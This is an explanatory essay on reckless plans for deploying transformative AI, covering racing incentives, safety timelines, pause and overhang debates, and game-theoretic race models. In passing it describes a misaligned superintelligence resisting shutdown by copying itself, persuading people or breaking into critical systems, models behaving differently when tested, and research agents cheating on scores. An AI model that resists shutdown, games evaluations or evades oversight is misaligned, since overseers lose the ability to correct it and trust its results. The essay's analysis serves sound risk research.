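# Reckless plans for deploying transformative AI, and when taking the risk is justified

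## What makes a deployment plan reckless

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the world economy and the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did, a comparison Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy made in 2016. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares his definition with three others and finds all four somewhat ambiguous, since it is hard to say what would count as a change of that size. The usual examples are artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as skilled humans in practically all cognitive work, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every domain. Experts disagree about when either will arrive. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecast dates have since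 moved closer quickly, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), and a few people think AGI is already here.

Some plans for building and using transformative AI accept a serious chance of catastrophe to beat a competitor, to keep a worse developer from getting there first, or to get the benefits sooner. Critics argue that these plans leave the world worse off. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which alternative the plans are compared with.

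### Deployment, alignment and failures that may be final

Deployment means using a system in ways that have real effects, including inside the company that built it. A system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend.

Alignment is difficult because developers do not program a modern system's goals directly. A central method is reinforcement learning, in which they reward behaviour that looks right. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. First, the reward is only a proxy for what the developer wants, and capable systems often find unintended ways of earning it. Second, developers reward what the system does while the reasons for its behaviour remain largely unknown, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but quite different behaviour afterwards. Recent models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes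 adapt their behaviour, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it looks.

A catastrophe is an outcome that kills a large part of humanity or permanently ends human control over the future. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, draw the line at 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight, and they list five routes to it:

- misaligned AGI takes power
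- a person or group that controls aligned AGI misuses it to dominate everyone else
- a state goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI first
- rapid changes wear down one social system after another until they collapse together
- people hand over power to AI systems bit by bit, under competitive pressure, until they can no longer take it back

Technical success at alignment closes only the route through misaligned AGI. The other four need political and social remedies as well.

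Engineers have usually made dangerous technologies safer by watching them fail and repairing the fault. A misaligned superintelligence might not allow a second attempt. It would have reason to prevent its own shutdown, which would thwart almost any aim it had. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could copy itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or gain leverage by breaking into critical systems. They think the only chance to stop it would come before it reached superintelligence. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* is more hopeful, and prioritizes safeguards that would let a developer notice and correct misalignment even in a deployed model. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the bumpers are meant for early AGI systems and the warning concerns systems far beyond them. On either view, a mistake is easier to repair if it comes to light while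 the system is less capable, and a fast plan leaves less time at those lower levels of capability.

### Who proposes fast plans

To race is to let the aim of reaching AGI before competitors govern one's decisions about AI development, and the front-runner's lead is the time by which it is ahead of the next developer. Among states, the most explicit calls to race have come from the United States. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such statements rest on the belief that AGI will confer a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all rivals. Proponents fear that an authoritarian government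 with this advantage might never lose power again.

Company leaders have made the same case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the advocates of racing, because both argued that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries reaching AGI first. The companies acknowledge the danger. In Google DeepMind's account of its approach to safety, Shah and colleagues (2025) write that AGI could bring transformative benefits but also poses significant risks, including harms serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, objects that the leading companies are pushing ahead despite the risks.

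A project may also plan to go first because it believes it is more careful than whoever comes next. This is unilateral deployment if one actor alone makes a decision whose consequences fall on everyone. Many actors could be in that position. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

One argument for speed does not depend on competition with a rival. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting for the sake of people now alive, who will die without the medical advances that superintelligence might bring. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström reads that paper and a recent one by Amodei as arguments for accelerating AI, and rejects both.

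### Plan, alternative and net effect

A plan is the whole course of action an actor commits to, including what to build, how fast, which checks to run before each release and what to do if a check fails. Judging each release separately can badly understate the total risk. Häggström supposes that a 2% chance of human extinction is tolerable for one new model. The same reasoning would then seem to permit the next model, and every competitor's models too. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 to the power *n*, which drops below one half at the 35th release. An actor that never accepts more than a 2% risk per release can therefore be following a plan that is more likely than not to end in extinction.

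A plan's own risk does not settle whether anyone should adopt it. That takes a comparison with the alternative, meaning what would happen if the actor did not adopt the plan. The net effect is the difference in expected value:

net effect = expected value under the plan − expected value under the best feasible alternative

A plan with a 20% chance of catastrophe can be good or bad depending on the alternatives. Assuming for simplicity that all futures without a catastrophe are equally good, the plan is good if the only alternative carries a 40% chance, because it reduces the risk by 20 percentage points. It is bad if an alternative with a 5% chance is available, because it then adds 15 points.

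If both alternatives are feasible, the plan should be compared with the 5% one, because the standard is the best feasible alternative. Anyone who defends the plan by citing the 40% alternative must also show that nothing safer is feasible. Absolute risk still matters in one respect, since it limits how much a search for safer plans could gain. The possible gain is large for a plan with a 20% risk but almost nothing for one with a risk of one in a million.

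Delaying deployment usually carries risks of its own. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay gives humanity more time to work on alignment but also prolongs its exposure to threats that a superintelligence could have reduced, such as engineered pathogens. McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and tends to raise it if the risk from AI is relatively low.

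Much of the disagreement about fast plans is about what would happen without them. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, not to Russian roulette, which a person can refuse to play without losing anything. Two people could agree on the odds of the operation and still give opposite advice, because they disagree about how ill the patient is or whether a safer treatment will soon exist.

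### Risky plans and reckless plans

A plan is risky if it has a serious chance of catastrophe, whether or not its net effect is good. A risky plan is reckless if an actor adopts it without the safety work or the comparison with alternatives that could justify it.

Criminal law draws a similar line. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a person acts recklessly if he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The risk must therefore be unjustifiable as well as large. The Code's Reporter explained that someone with a legitimate aim can take a serious risk without being reckless, and gave surgery as the example, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*. The definition also does not require harm to result, so a driver who takes a blind bend at twice the speed limit is reckless even if the road happens to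 be empty.

The legal definition of "reckless" fits AI plans imperfectly because it requires the risk to be unjustifiable. Under that definition, the claim that reckless plans make outcomes worse would be true or nearly true by definition, and it would give no information about any real plan. A government that wanted to race would reply that its own plan was not reckless in that sense, and the disagreement would remain. The argument has to show that reckless plans cause harm, so the definition cannot assume it. Before anyone knows how a plan will turn out, people can often establish whether the actor did the safety work and compared the alternatives.

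A reckless plan can still have a good net effect, because the actor may be lucky or may have skipped a comparison that would have favoured the plan. A careful plan can likewise end in disaster. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists of the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The three who studied the question closely judged it very unlikely, but in their report, dated 1946, they still called further work "highly desirable". Physicists now know that the explosion could not have ignited the atmosphere, but Häggström points out that those in charge did not know it then. He sees a similarity in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company judged the model "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, and added that the risks needed further research. OpenAI released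 the model and no catastrophe followed, but that does not show that the checks were good enough.

### The argument in six premises

The case against reckless plans comes down to six premises.

1. Faster deployment leaves less safety work done at each level of capability. If development runs twice as fast, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put it, researchers have half as long to work with the systems of any given level before stronger ones replace them.
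2. The loss is shared, so competitors accept more risk than is good for all. Whoever wins keeps much of the prize and bears only part of the disaster.
3. The plan makes rivals act worse, and its prize is smaller than promised. Rivals who see one actor racing have more reason to race too, and theft or sabotage may wipe out a lead before it turns into dominance.
4. Holding back would not simply hand the same deployment to someone worse. Rivals may be further behind than they seem, or may slow down when the front-runner does.
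5. The benefits lost by waiting do not outweigh the risk removed. This covers the lives that earlier medical progress would save as well as protection against other dangers.
6. A better alternative is feasible. Candidates range from a front-runner that spends part of its lead on safety to an international agreement with inspections.

If all six hold for a plan, its net effect is negative.

The comparison with an alternative depends on premises 1, 4, 5 and 6, so a critic needs to refute only one of them. If moving quickly does not reduce safety, perhaps because researchers learn most about alignment from the newest systems, then waiting removes none of the risk it was meant to remove. If a less careful developer would deploy the same system in the same month, holding back only leaves the deployment to that developer. If the disadvantages of delay outweigh the reduction in risk, the slower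 plan is worse overall, even though it is safer. And if no government or company could carry out the better alternative, it does not belong in the comparison.

Premises 2 and 3 play a different role in the argument. Premise 2 is the reason we can't expect competition to weed out bad plans. If it were false, the competitors' interests would match everyone else's, but they could still misjudge the odds, and a bad plan would still be bad. If premise 3 is true, the plan does more harm and less good. Weakening premise 3 isn't enough to justify the plan, but a critic who overturns it by showing that winning would prevent a permanent tyranny at little risk of war may well have justified the plan.

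An argument that needs several premises to be true at once is easy to overrate. If each of the four comparative premises has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only 41%. In fact they are not independent. If rivals would deploy dangerous systems whatever anyone else did, that would cast doubt on both premise 4 and many of the alternatives under premise 6. A premise may also be true for one plan and false for another, so a front-runner two years ahead could be judged differently from one two weeks ahead.

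Refuting a premise defeats the argument that the plan is harmful, but it does not show that the plan is good. The proponent must still use the same comparison to show that the plan's net effect is positive.

### Self-interest and the common good

Whether a plan serves its author and whether it is good for the world are separate questions, and writers on racing often answer only one of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine the claim that a nation should race because racing is in its own interest. They note that the moral claim, that the nation ought to race, requires the further assumption that the world would be much better off if this nation won. They argue that racing is not even in the nation's own interest, and that the same arguments undermine the moral claim.

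That is plainly right for some of their arguments. Human extinction would kill the racing nation's own citizens too, so an extinction risk too high for that nation is also too high for the world. Other arguments do not carry over so easily. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first nation to reach AGI could use it to dominate the others. If they are right, the winner would gain less from the race, but everyone else may well be better off.

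A plan that is good for its author can still be bad for the world. *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept even higher risks. The post concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. For example, a technique could make a deployment safe enough for a selfish actor to accept but still too risky to be good for everyone. Häggström makes a related point when he compares an AI company to a taxi driver who proposes to jump an opening bridge with passengers in the car.

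"Good for the world" can mean more than one thing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance, which counts only what happens to people who already exist. According to a note published with the paper, this sets aside the impersonal perspective, which aims to minimise existential risk, and judging which timeline is best all things considered would require weighing other factors too. On the impersonal view, extinction also prevents every later generation from existing, so the same 20% risk weighs far more heavily. A plan that is good for its author can therefore be bad for people now alive, and one that is good for people now alive can be bad once future generations are counted.

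## Whether faster development means less safety

The case against reckless plans assumes that faster deployment leaves less safety work done at each level of capability. Faster development gives researchers less time at each level, but it also gives them newer systems to study sooner, and those systems can increasingly do some of the studying themselves. The assumption therefore holds only if faster development speeds up safety work less than it speeds up capability gains.

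### Carlsmith's safety range

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about AI risk in his own name, set out a simple model in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) that places AI systems on a single scale of power. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The developer avoids disaster as long as its frontier stays inside its safety range.

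Whether faster development means less safety depends on three factors. Safety progress extends the range of capabilities that can be developed safely, for example through better control of a system's motivations or tighter limits on what it could do if it went wrong. Risk evaluation is how the developer learns where the capability frontier and the edge of the safe range are. Capability restraint is the ability to hold the frontier back when it is about to leave that range. Carlsmith compares this to an expedition into a dark cave where toxic slime coats parts of the rock. A heat lamp melts the slime and a flashlight shows where it is, but the explorers must also be able to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime in their way.

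Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that much current safety research does little good if developers can't stop. A lot of this research evaluates risk, through tests for dangerous capabilities such as deception, forecasts of AI progress, and audits that look for misaligned objectives. If a test reveals that the next model is unsafe and the developer releases it anyway because a rival is close behind, the test has prevented very little. AI control, a set of methods for using a system safely even if it is misaligned, also depends on being able to stop, because most researchers admit that these methods work only up to a certain level of capability. Racing therefore makes much of the safety research that its advocates rely on less effective.

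Evaluations keep some of their value in a race. A bad result can still show researchers which problem to work on, or lead a developer to limit who may use the model. A developer can also show some restraint even if it can't accept a long delay. If it can wait a month but not a year, it will still benefit from a test that finds a fault it can repair in three weeks.

Carlsmith lists several things the model leaves out. Capability has many dimensions, safety is a matter of probability, and a developer may choose an unsafe way to build something it could have built safely. There are several developers, and one company's caution does not protect anyone from the others. The model also does not specify how quickly the safety range grows, and the premise about speed depends on that rate.

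### Half the time at each level

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that doubling the speed of AI development halves the time researchers have with each generation of systems. Researchers then make less safety progress at each level of capability, so they have made less in total by the time development reaches any higher level. If higher levels are more dangerous, the faster path is less safe.

The total amount of safety work completed before a given level is

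S = r₁T₁ + r₂T₂ + … + rₙTₙ

where T is the time spent at each earlier level and r is the rate of safety work during that time. If 200 researchers work through five levels that last a year each, they put in 1,000 researcher-years. At double speed they put in 500. If competition also moves a quarter of them to capabilities research, the total falls to 375. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a shift of this kind, because fierce competition rewards work that raises capabilities or fends off rivals.

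The argument holds if all else is equal, but in practice r, the rate of safety work, may change too. A developer in a race may attract more money and hire more safety researchers. Faster development therefore does not necessarily reduce safety, but a project that halves T, its development time, has to double r to get the same amount of safety work done.

Hiring more researchers can't always speed up safety work. Some experiments take a month regardless of the size of the team, and researchers often can't design the next experiment until they have seen the last result. Nobody knows how much labour the hardest technical problems will need. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view, a racer is betting that these problems will turn out to be fairly easy.

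Politics and society are even harder to speed up. Democratic legislation takes time, especially if the public is to have a say in it, and institutions and customs adjust slowly to new technology. This matters because several routes to catastrophe remain even if AI is technically aligned. To prevent a war over AGI, for example, the United States and China might need an agreement that removes the loser's incentive to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI can help a little, since there is evidence that language models can improve political deliberation. But racing also encourages secrecy, which limits what the public can deliberate about. Even if a project moved twice as fast and doubled its technical safety work to match, governments would have half the time to respond.

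### Danger per year and danger per step

Going slowly also carries risk, because it prolongs exposure to the other threats that McAleese described. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Bostrom's 2014 distinction between state risk and step risk. State risk comes from remaining in a dangerous situation, such as a world with nuclear arsenals and possible engineered pandemics. It is a hazard, meaning the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Step risk comes from a transition, such as deploying a system more capable than any before it, and depends mainly on how well people have prepared.

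Slower development reduces step risk if people use the extra time to prepare, but it adds to the state risk that the world runs before superintelligence arrives. If *h* is the yearly hazard, *d* the number of years of delay and *p* the remaining risk of the step itself, then

chance of avoiding catastrophe = (1 − h)^d × (1 − p)

A step in AI development might carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, while each year of delay carries a separate 0.1% risk. Without delay, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%. If a five-year delay lowers the step's risk to 15%, that chance rises to about 84.6%. If the delay lowers the step's risk only to 19.7%, the chance falls slightly, to about 79.9%.

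In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith uses a figure of 0.1% a year for the risk from existential threats other than AI, or roughly 10% over a century. At that rate, a year's delay offsets the risk it adds if it reduces misalignment risk by about a tenth of a percentage point. He thinks that would be easy for at least the first few years, provided that everyone slowed down together and the delay had no other side effects. His example also shows that a slowdown should end once another year would add more danger than it removes, even if no one has proved that AI is safe.

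The hazard can change over time, and part of it comes from AI. As systems become more capable, more people may be able to make biological weapons, and defences may not improve fast enough to keep up. Carlsmith counts this as a reason for any pause to come earlier, since a pause at a higher level of capability would leave the world with more dangerous technology while it lasted. But AI tools could also lower the hazard during a pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that misuse and misalignment could cause a catastrophe long after the first AGI, so some of the hazard would continue even if AGI arrived sooner.

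### Whether safety research needs the newest systems

Advocates of speed reply that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman reported that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. *The Checklist*, an essay on what Anthropic would need to do to succeed at AI safety, likewise says that safety work depends in large part on access to frontier technology. If so, slowing AI development also slows safety research, and the extra time is worth much less than it appears.

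Findings from small models sometimes fail to hold on large ones. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents looked for better ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. On small open models, their best method recovered 97% of the performance gap between the weak teacher and the strong model's best possible result, compared with 23% for two human researchers. When Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company cautions that it tried only one method and scored it in a simple way, so the failure may be due more to the design of that trial than to a general problem with using small models.

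But researchers who need a frontier system also need time with it, and faster development can reduce that time. Two projects might both reach a dangerous level of capability in six years, one by advancing steadily and the other by reaching the level just below it in three years and staying there for the remaining three. The second project gives its researchers much longer with the systems that matter most. The objection therefore counts against slowing down early, when the available systems still differ greatly from the dangerous ones, and in favour of slowing down late. Carlsmith calls one version of slowing down late "burning a lead", in which a developer that is ahead of its rivals uses the extra time to work on safety. He also wants any wider slowdown to allow alignment research on real AI systems to continue.

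A pause is still hard to time, because the danger per year is a reason to pause early and the need for capable systems is a reason to pause late. The claim in *The Checklist* gives a single laboratory a good reason to keep up, since one that falls behind loses access to the newest systems. It isn't a reason for the whole frontier to move faster, because every laboratory could keep its place if they all slowed down together.

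### Whether AI can do the safety research

A more ambitious reply is that AI systems will take over the research. If a new generation makes safety researchers ten times as productive, half the usual time with it would still produce five times the usual work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how far current systems can do such work. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs).

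For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to improve a small open-weight model. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single GPU and received a score. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours, and could build on the other agents' results. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance the method closed. It combined results from three to five benchmarks, and failure on any one made the total zero. The rules forbade copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

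In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten failures. Their top methods also beat the original models on tests the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with 2.5 years of experience on average, for proposals on seven of the failures. Each researcher spent up to eight hours on one failure. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20%. These figures overstate the agents' advantage, because the 20% is an average over six people, and Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one. The humans also could not test and revise their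 ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison.

A smaller trial came closer to what a fast plan would require, which is for today's model to align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little time, but the score covers only the ten chosen failures and comes from the same automated audit on which Sonnet was trying to raise the score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

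Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that later ones might.

All of this concerns failures that someone already knows how to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the decisive work goes beyond such measurement. They imagine a programme in which each generation of AI helps to establish whether the next is safe to deploy. Someone has to judge what test results imply about behaviour in situations too dangerous to test, and combine many pieces of evidence that share the same hidden assumptions. Human judgement about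 such questions is often wrong in systematic ways, so agents trained on human approval will learn to produce mistakes that humans approve of. The result could be a convincing safety assessment of a dangerous system, even if no agent intended to deceive anyone.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment they might come to light only after deployment. Capabilities researchers have an easier time, because they can train a model, measure its performance and try again. Automation may therefore speed up their work more than it speeds up safety research. If it triples the pace of capabilities research and only doubles the pace of safety research, the amount of safety work done per step of capabilities progress falls by a third. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because harder failures may appear only when agents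 work for days at a time, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably.

AIs that do research will probably speed up safety work a great deal, but Carlsmith notes that even if they do nearly all the alignment research, it still matters how long they have. A month with capable and trustworthy AI researchers could be worth more than a year without them, which is another reason to save the slow part of a plan for late in development. However, Bowkis and colleagues expect humans to make wrong judgements, including about whether the AIs are trustworthy.

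### Whether a pause makes the next jump larger

Altman's 2023 statement makes a different argument for moving early. He expected shorter timelines to bring a slower takeoff, the passage from the first AGI to much more powerful systems, because less unused computing power (a "compute overhang") would have accumulated. If governments banned large training runs for several years, manufacturers would still make chips and researchers would still improve algorithms. The ban would give researchers more time beforehand, but once it ended, a developer could immediately train a far larger model, skipping the intermediate levels where researchers most need time to notice problems and learn to correct them.

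The jump could be large even if nobody built another chip. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If that continued through a two-year pause, the same chips would provide eight times as much effective computing power by the end. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 28 times.

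OpenAI's later conduct fits poorly with this argument. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* argues that Altman's plans to expand chip production undermined his case for moving early, which depended on computing power being scarce. A later comment by the author on a copy of the article, *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, adds that OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. This inconsistency does not refute the argument. But now that the building boom has ended the period of scarce chips, the argument is no longer a reason to hurry, and is instead a stronger reason to worry about a pause that leaves the new data centres standing and then ends abruptly.

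It is uncertain how fully AI development would catch up after a pause. That depends partly on whether algorithms keep improving while the large computers stand idle. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), investment in computing also drives algorithmic progress, so algorithms improve more slowly when computing grows more slowly. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that developers learn by doing. A training run ten times larger than the last will go better if the developer completed the smaller run a year earlier, and a pause removes that practice. Both points suggest that development would not immediately reach the level it would have reached without the pause.

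The history of other technologies offers only weak guidance. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* finds that surges in progress after a pause are uncommon. Land speed records partly fit the pattern, and the US navy between the world wars may have too. The author still concludes that nobody knows whether AI would advance extremely fast after a pause.

The design of a slowdown matters more than these analogies. A fixed ceiling on training runs that expires on a set date makes the jump Altman described more likely. AI Impacts suggests raising the ceiling gradually or tying training runs to safety evaluations. Carlsmith prefers standards that apply again at every new level to one long pause followed by an unrestricted race. If the rules stay in force, developers can't use the whole surplus at once. Carlsmith still counts overhang among the ways restraint could do harm.

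### Whether haste has reduced safety in practice

The arguments so far show how speed could reduce safety, but it is harder to show that it has. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count races among the factors that make every kind of AI risk worse, because they create pressure to deploy systems before adequate testing. This claim about incentives is plausible, but establishing that the pressure shortens testing would require comparing how long developers tested similar models when rivals were close and when they were not.

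It is also unclear whether pressure to move faster affects the resources that companies devote to safety. Grey and Segerie reproduce grades from the Future of Life Institute's safety index for summer 2025, which covered seven AI companies. None scored above a D for its preparations against existential risk, even though companies were claiming that they would reach AGI within the decade. Competition may explain the poor grades, but so may doubts about the danger or uncertainty about what adequate preparation would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence, reportedly broke the promise, and disbanded the team in 2024. The reports don't establish that OpenAI withheld the computing power in order to move faster.

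The automated alignment studies come closer to testing the halved-time argument, since they recorded what the same agents achieved as they spent longer on the same problem. In the August study, scores on all ten failures rose as the agents made more attempts. In the earlier one, the agents needed 800 cumulative hours over five days to reach their final result. Stopping either search early would have left researchers with worse methods. But the August searches ended after 48 hours at most, some of them because progress had levelled off, so several more months would probably have added little on those benchmarks. Extra months might matter for failures that take days of agent activity to appear, but neither study measured how quickly researchers can fix those.

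## Why competitors take risks that none would take alone

A catastrophe would harm the developer that caused it along with everyone else, so even a selfish developer has a reason to be careful. According to premise 2, competition weakens this reason enough that competitors accept more risk than is good for them as a group. Most of the evidence comes from formal models, which can show under what conditions a dangerous race is rational but not whether real developers face those conditions.

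### Cutting safety to win

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

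Two numbers, µ and *e*, describe the competition. A high µ means that capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so it doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε gains and loses something:

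- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/µ.
- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now less safe by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so no team wants to change its choice:

se/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en)

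The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*) when µ is below *en*. If µ is higher, all teams choose complete safety.

With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. A team without rivals would choose complete safety, because it would gain nothing by cutting corners. If two teams both chose complete safety, each would have an even chance of winning a prize worth 1, or 0.5 on average. In equilibrium, each can expect only 0.25, because the winner's AI causes a disaster half the time. Even so, neither team can improve its position by becoming more careful alone.

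Halving the enmity between the two teams reduces the probability of disaster to zero, because the gain from winning is then too small to justify any cut in safety. The race is therefore dangerous only if the teams care enough about who wins, and how much they care is an assumption of the model.

### What competitors know about each other

That calculation assumed complete ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows its own capability, and if every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 1:

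| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it has to limit its safety level to keep the runner-up from overtaking. If the leader's safety level is *s* and its lead in capability is Δ, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. It would then expect a payoff of about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) from losing, where *e* is the level of enmity. Overtaking is better for the runner-up if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e*. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3. The average lead between two teams is one third when µ = 1, so the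 average probability of disaster at full enmity is two thirds.

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A leader that knows its rival is just behind gives up almost all its precautions, which it would have no reason to do if it didn't know. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the largest risks, since they can't win otherwise.

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high, because a weak and reckless team is then unlikely to beat several others. With µ = 6 and enmity of one half, the probability of disaster is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

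The model leaves out most of what could restrain a race. Teams choose their safety level once, so they can't watch a rival, respond to what it does or make an agreement. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, although in practice a more reliable system may also be a better product. The model also takes no account of anyone outside the race. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes do better to keep their progress secret, but add that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement would need.

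### How much of the danger each lab counts

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds time to the analysis. It models three labs during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and decides how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers.

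The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

where *F* is the level of capability, *Ḟ* is the speed at which it rises and *S* is the safety knowledge that researchers have built up. The term *h*(*F*) is the danger of having systems of that capability in use, and *k*(*F*) × *Ḟ* is the danger of moving on to stronger ones. This resembles Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk, except that here both come from AI. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the usual rate multiplies the hazard at every later level by about 0.36, which is what labs gain by slowing down.

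A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. Otherwise, each lab keeps its business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. Finishing a year ahead of a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against that rival by 2.5, but doesn't guarantee it.

Gan compares three labs that each choose their own research share with three labs under a common rule. The rule sets the same share for all of them, at the level that is best for the group.

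| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

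The common rule nearly stops capability research. Takeoff still ends after 69 months because the labs' computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually amounts to a lot. The rule is also best only for the labs. It doesn't account for what customers would gain from having better AI sooner, or for the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

The difference in speed comes from what a lab requires before it will wait another month. Waiting costs 0.25% of the value at stake, because the labs discount later income. Under a common rule, the labs wait if an extra month lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up over the whole period, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A lab that decides alone requires about 8.3 points, or 33 times as much:

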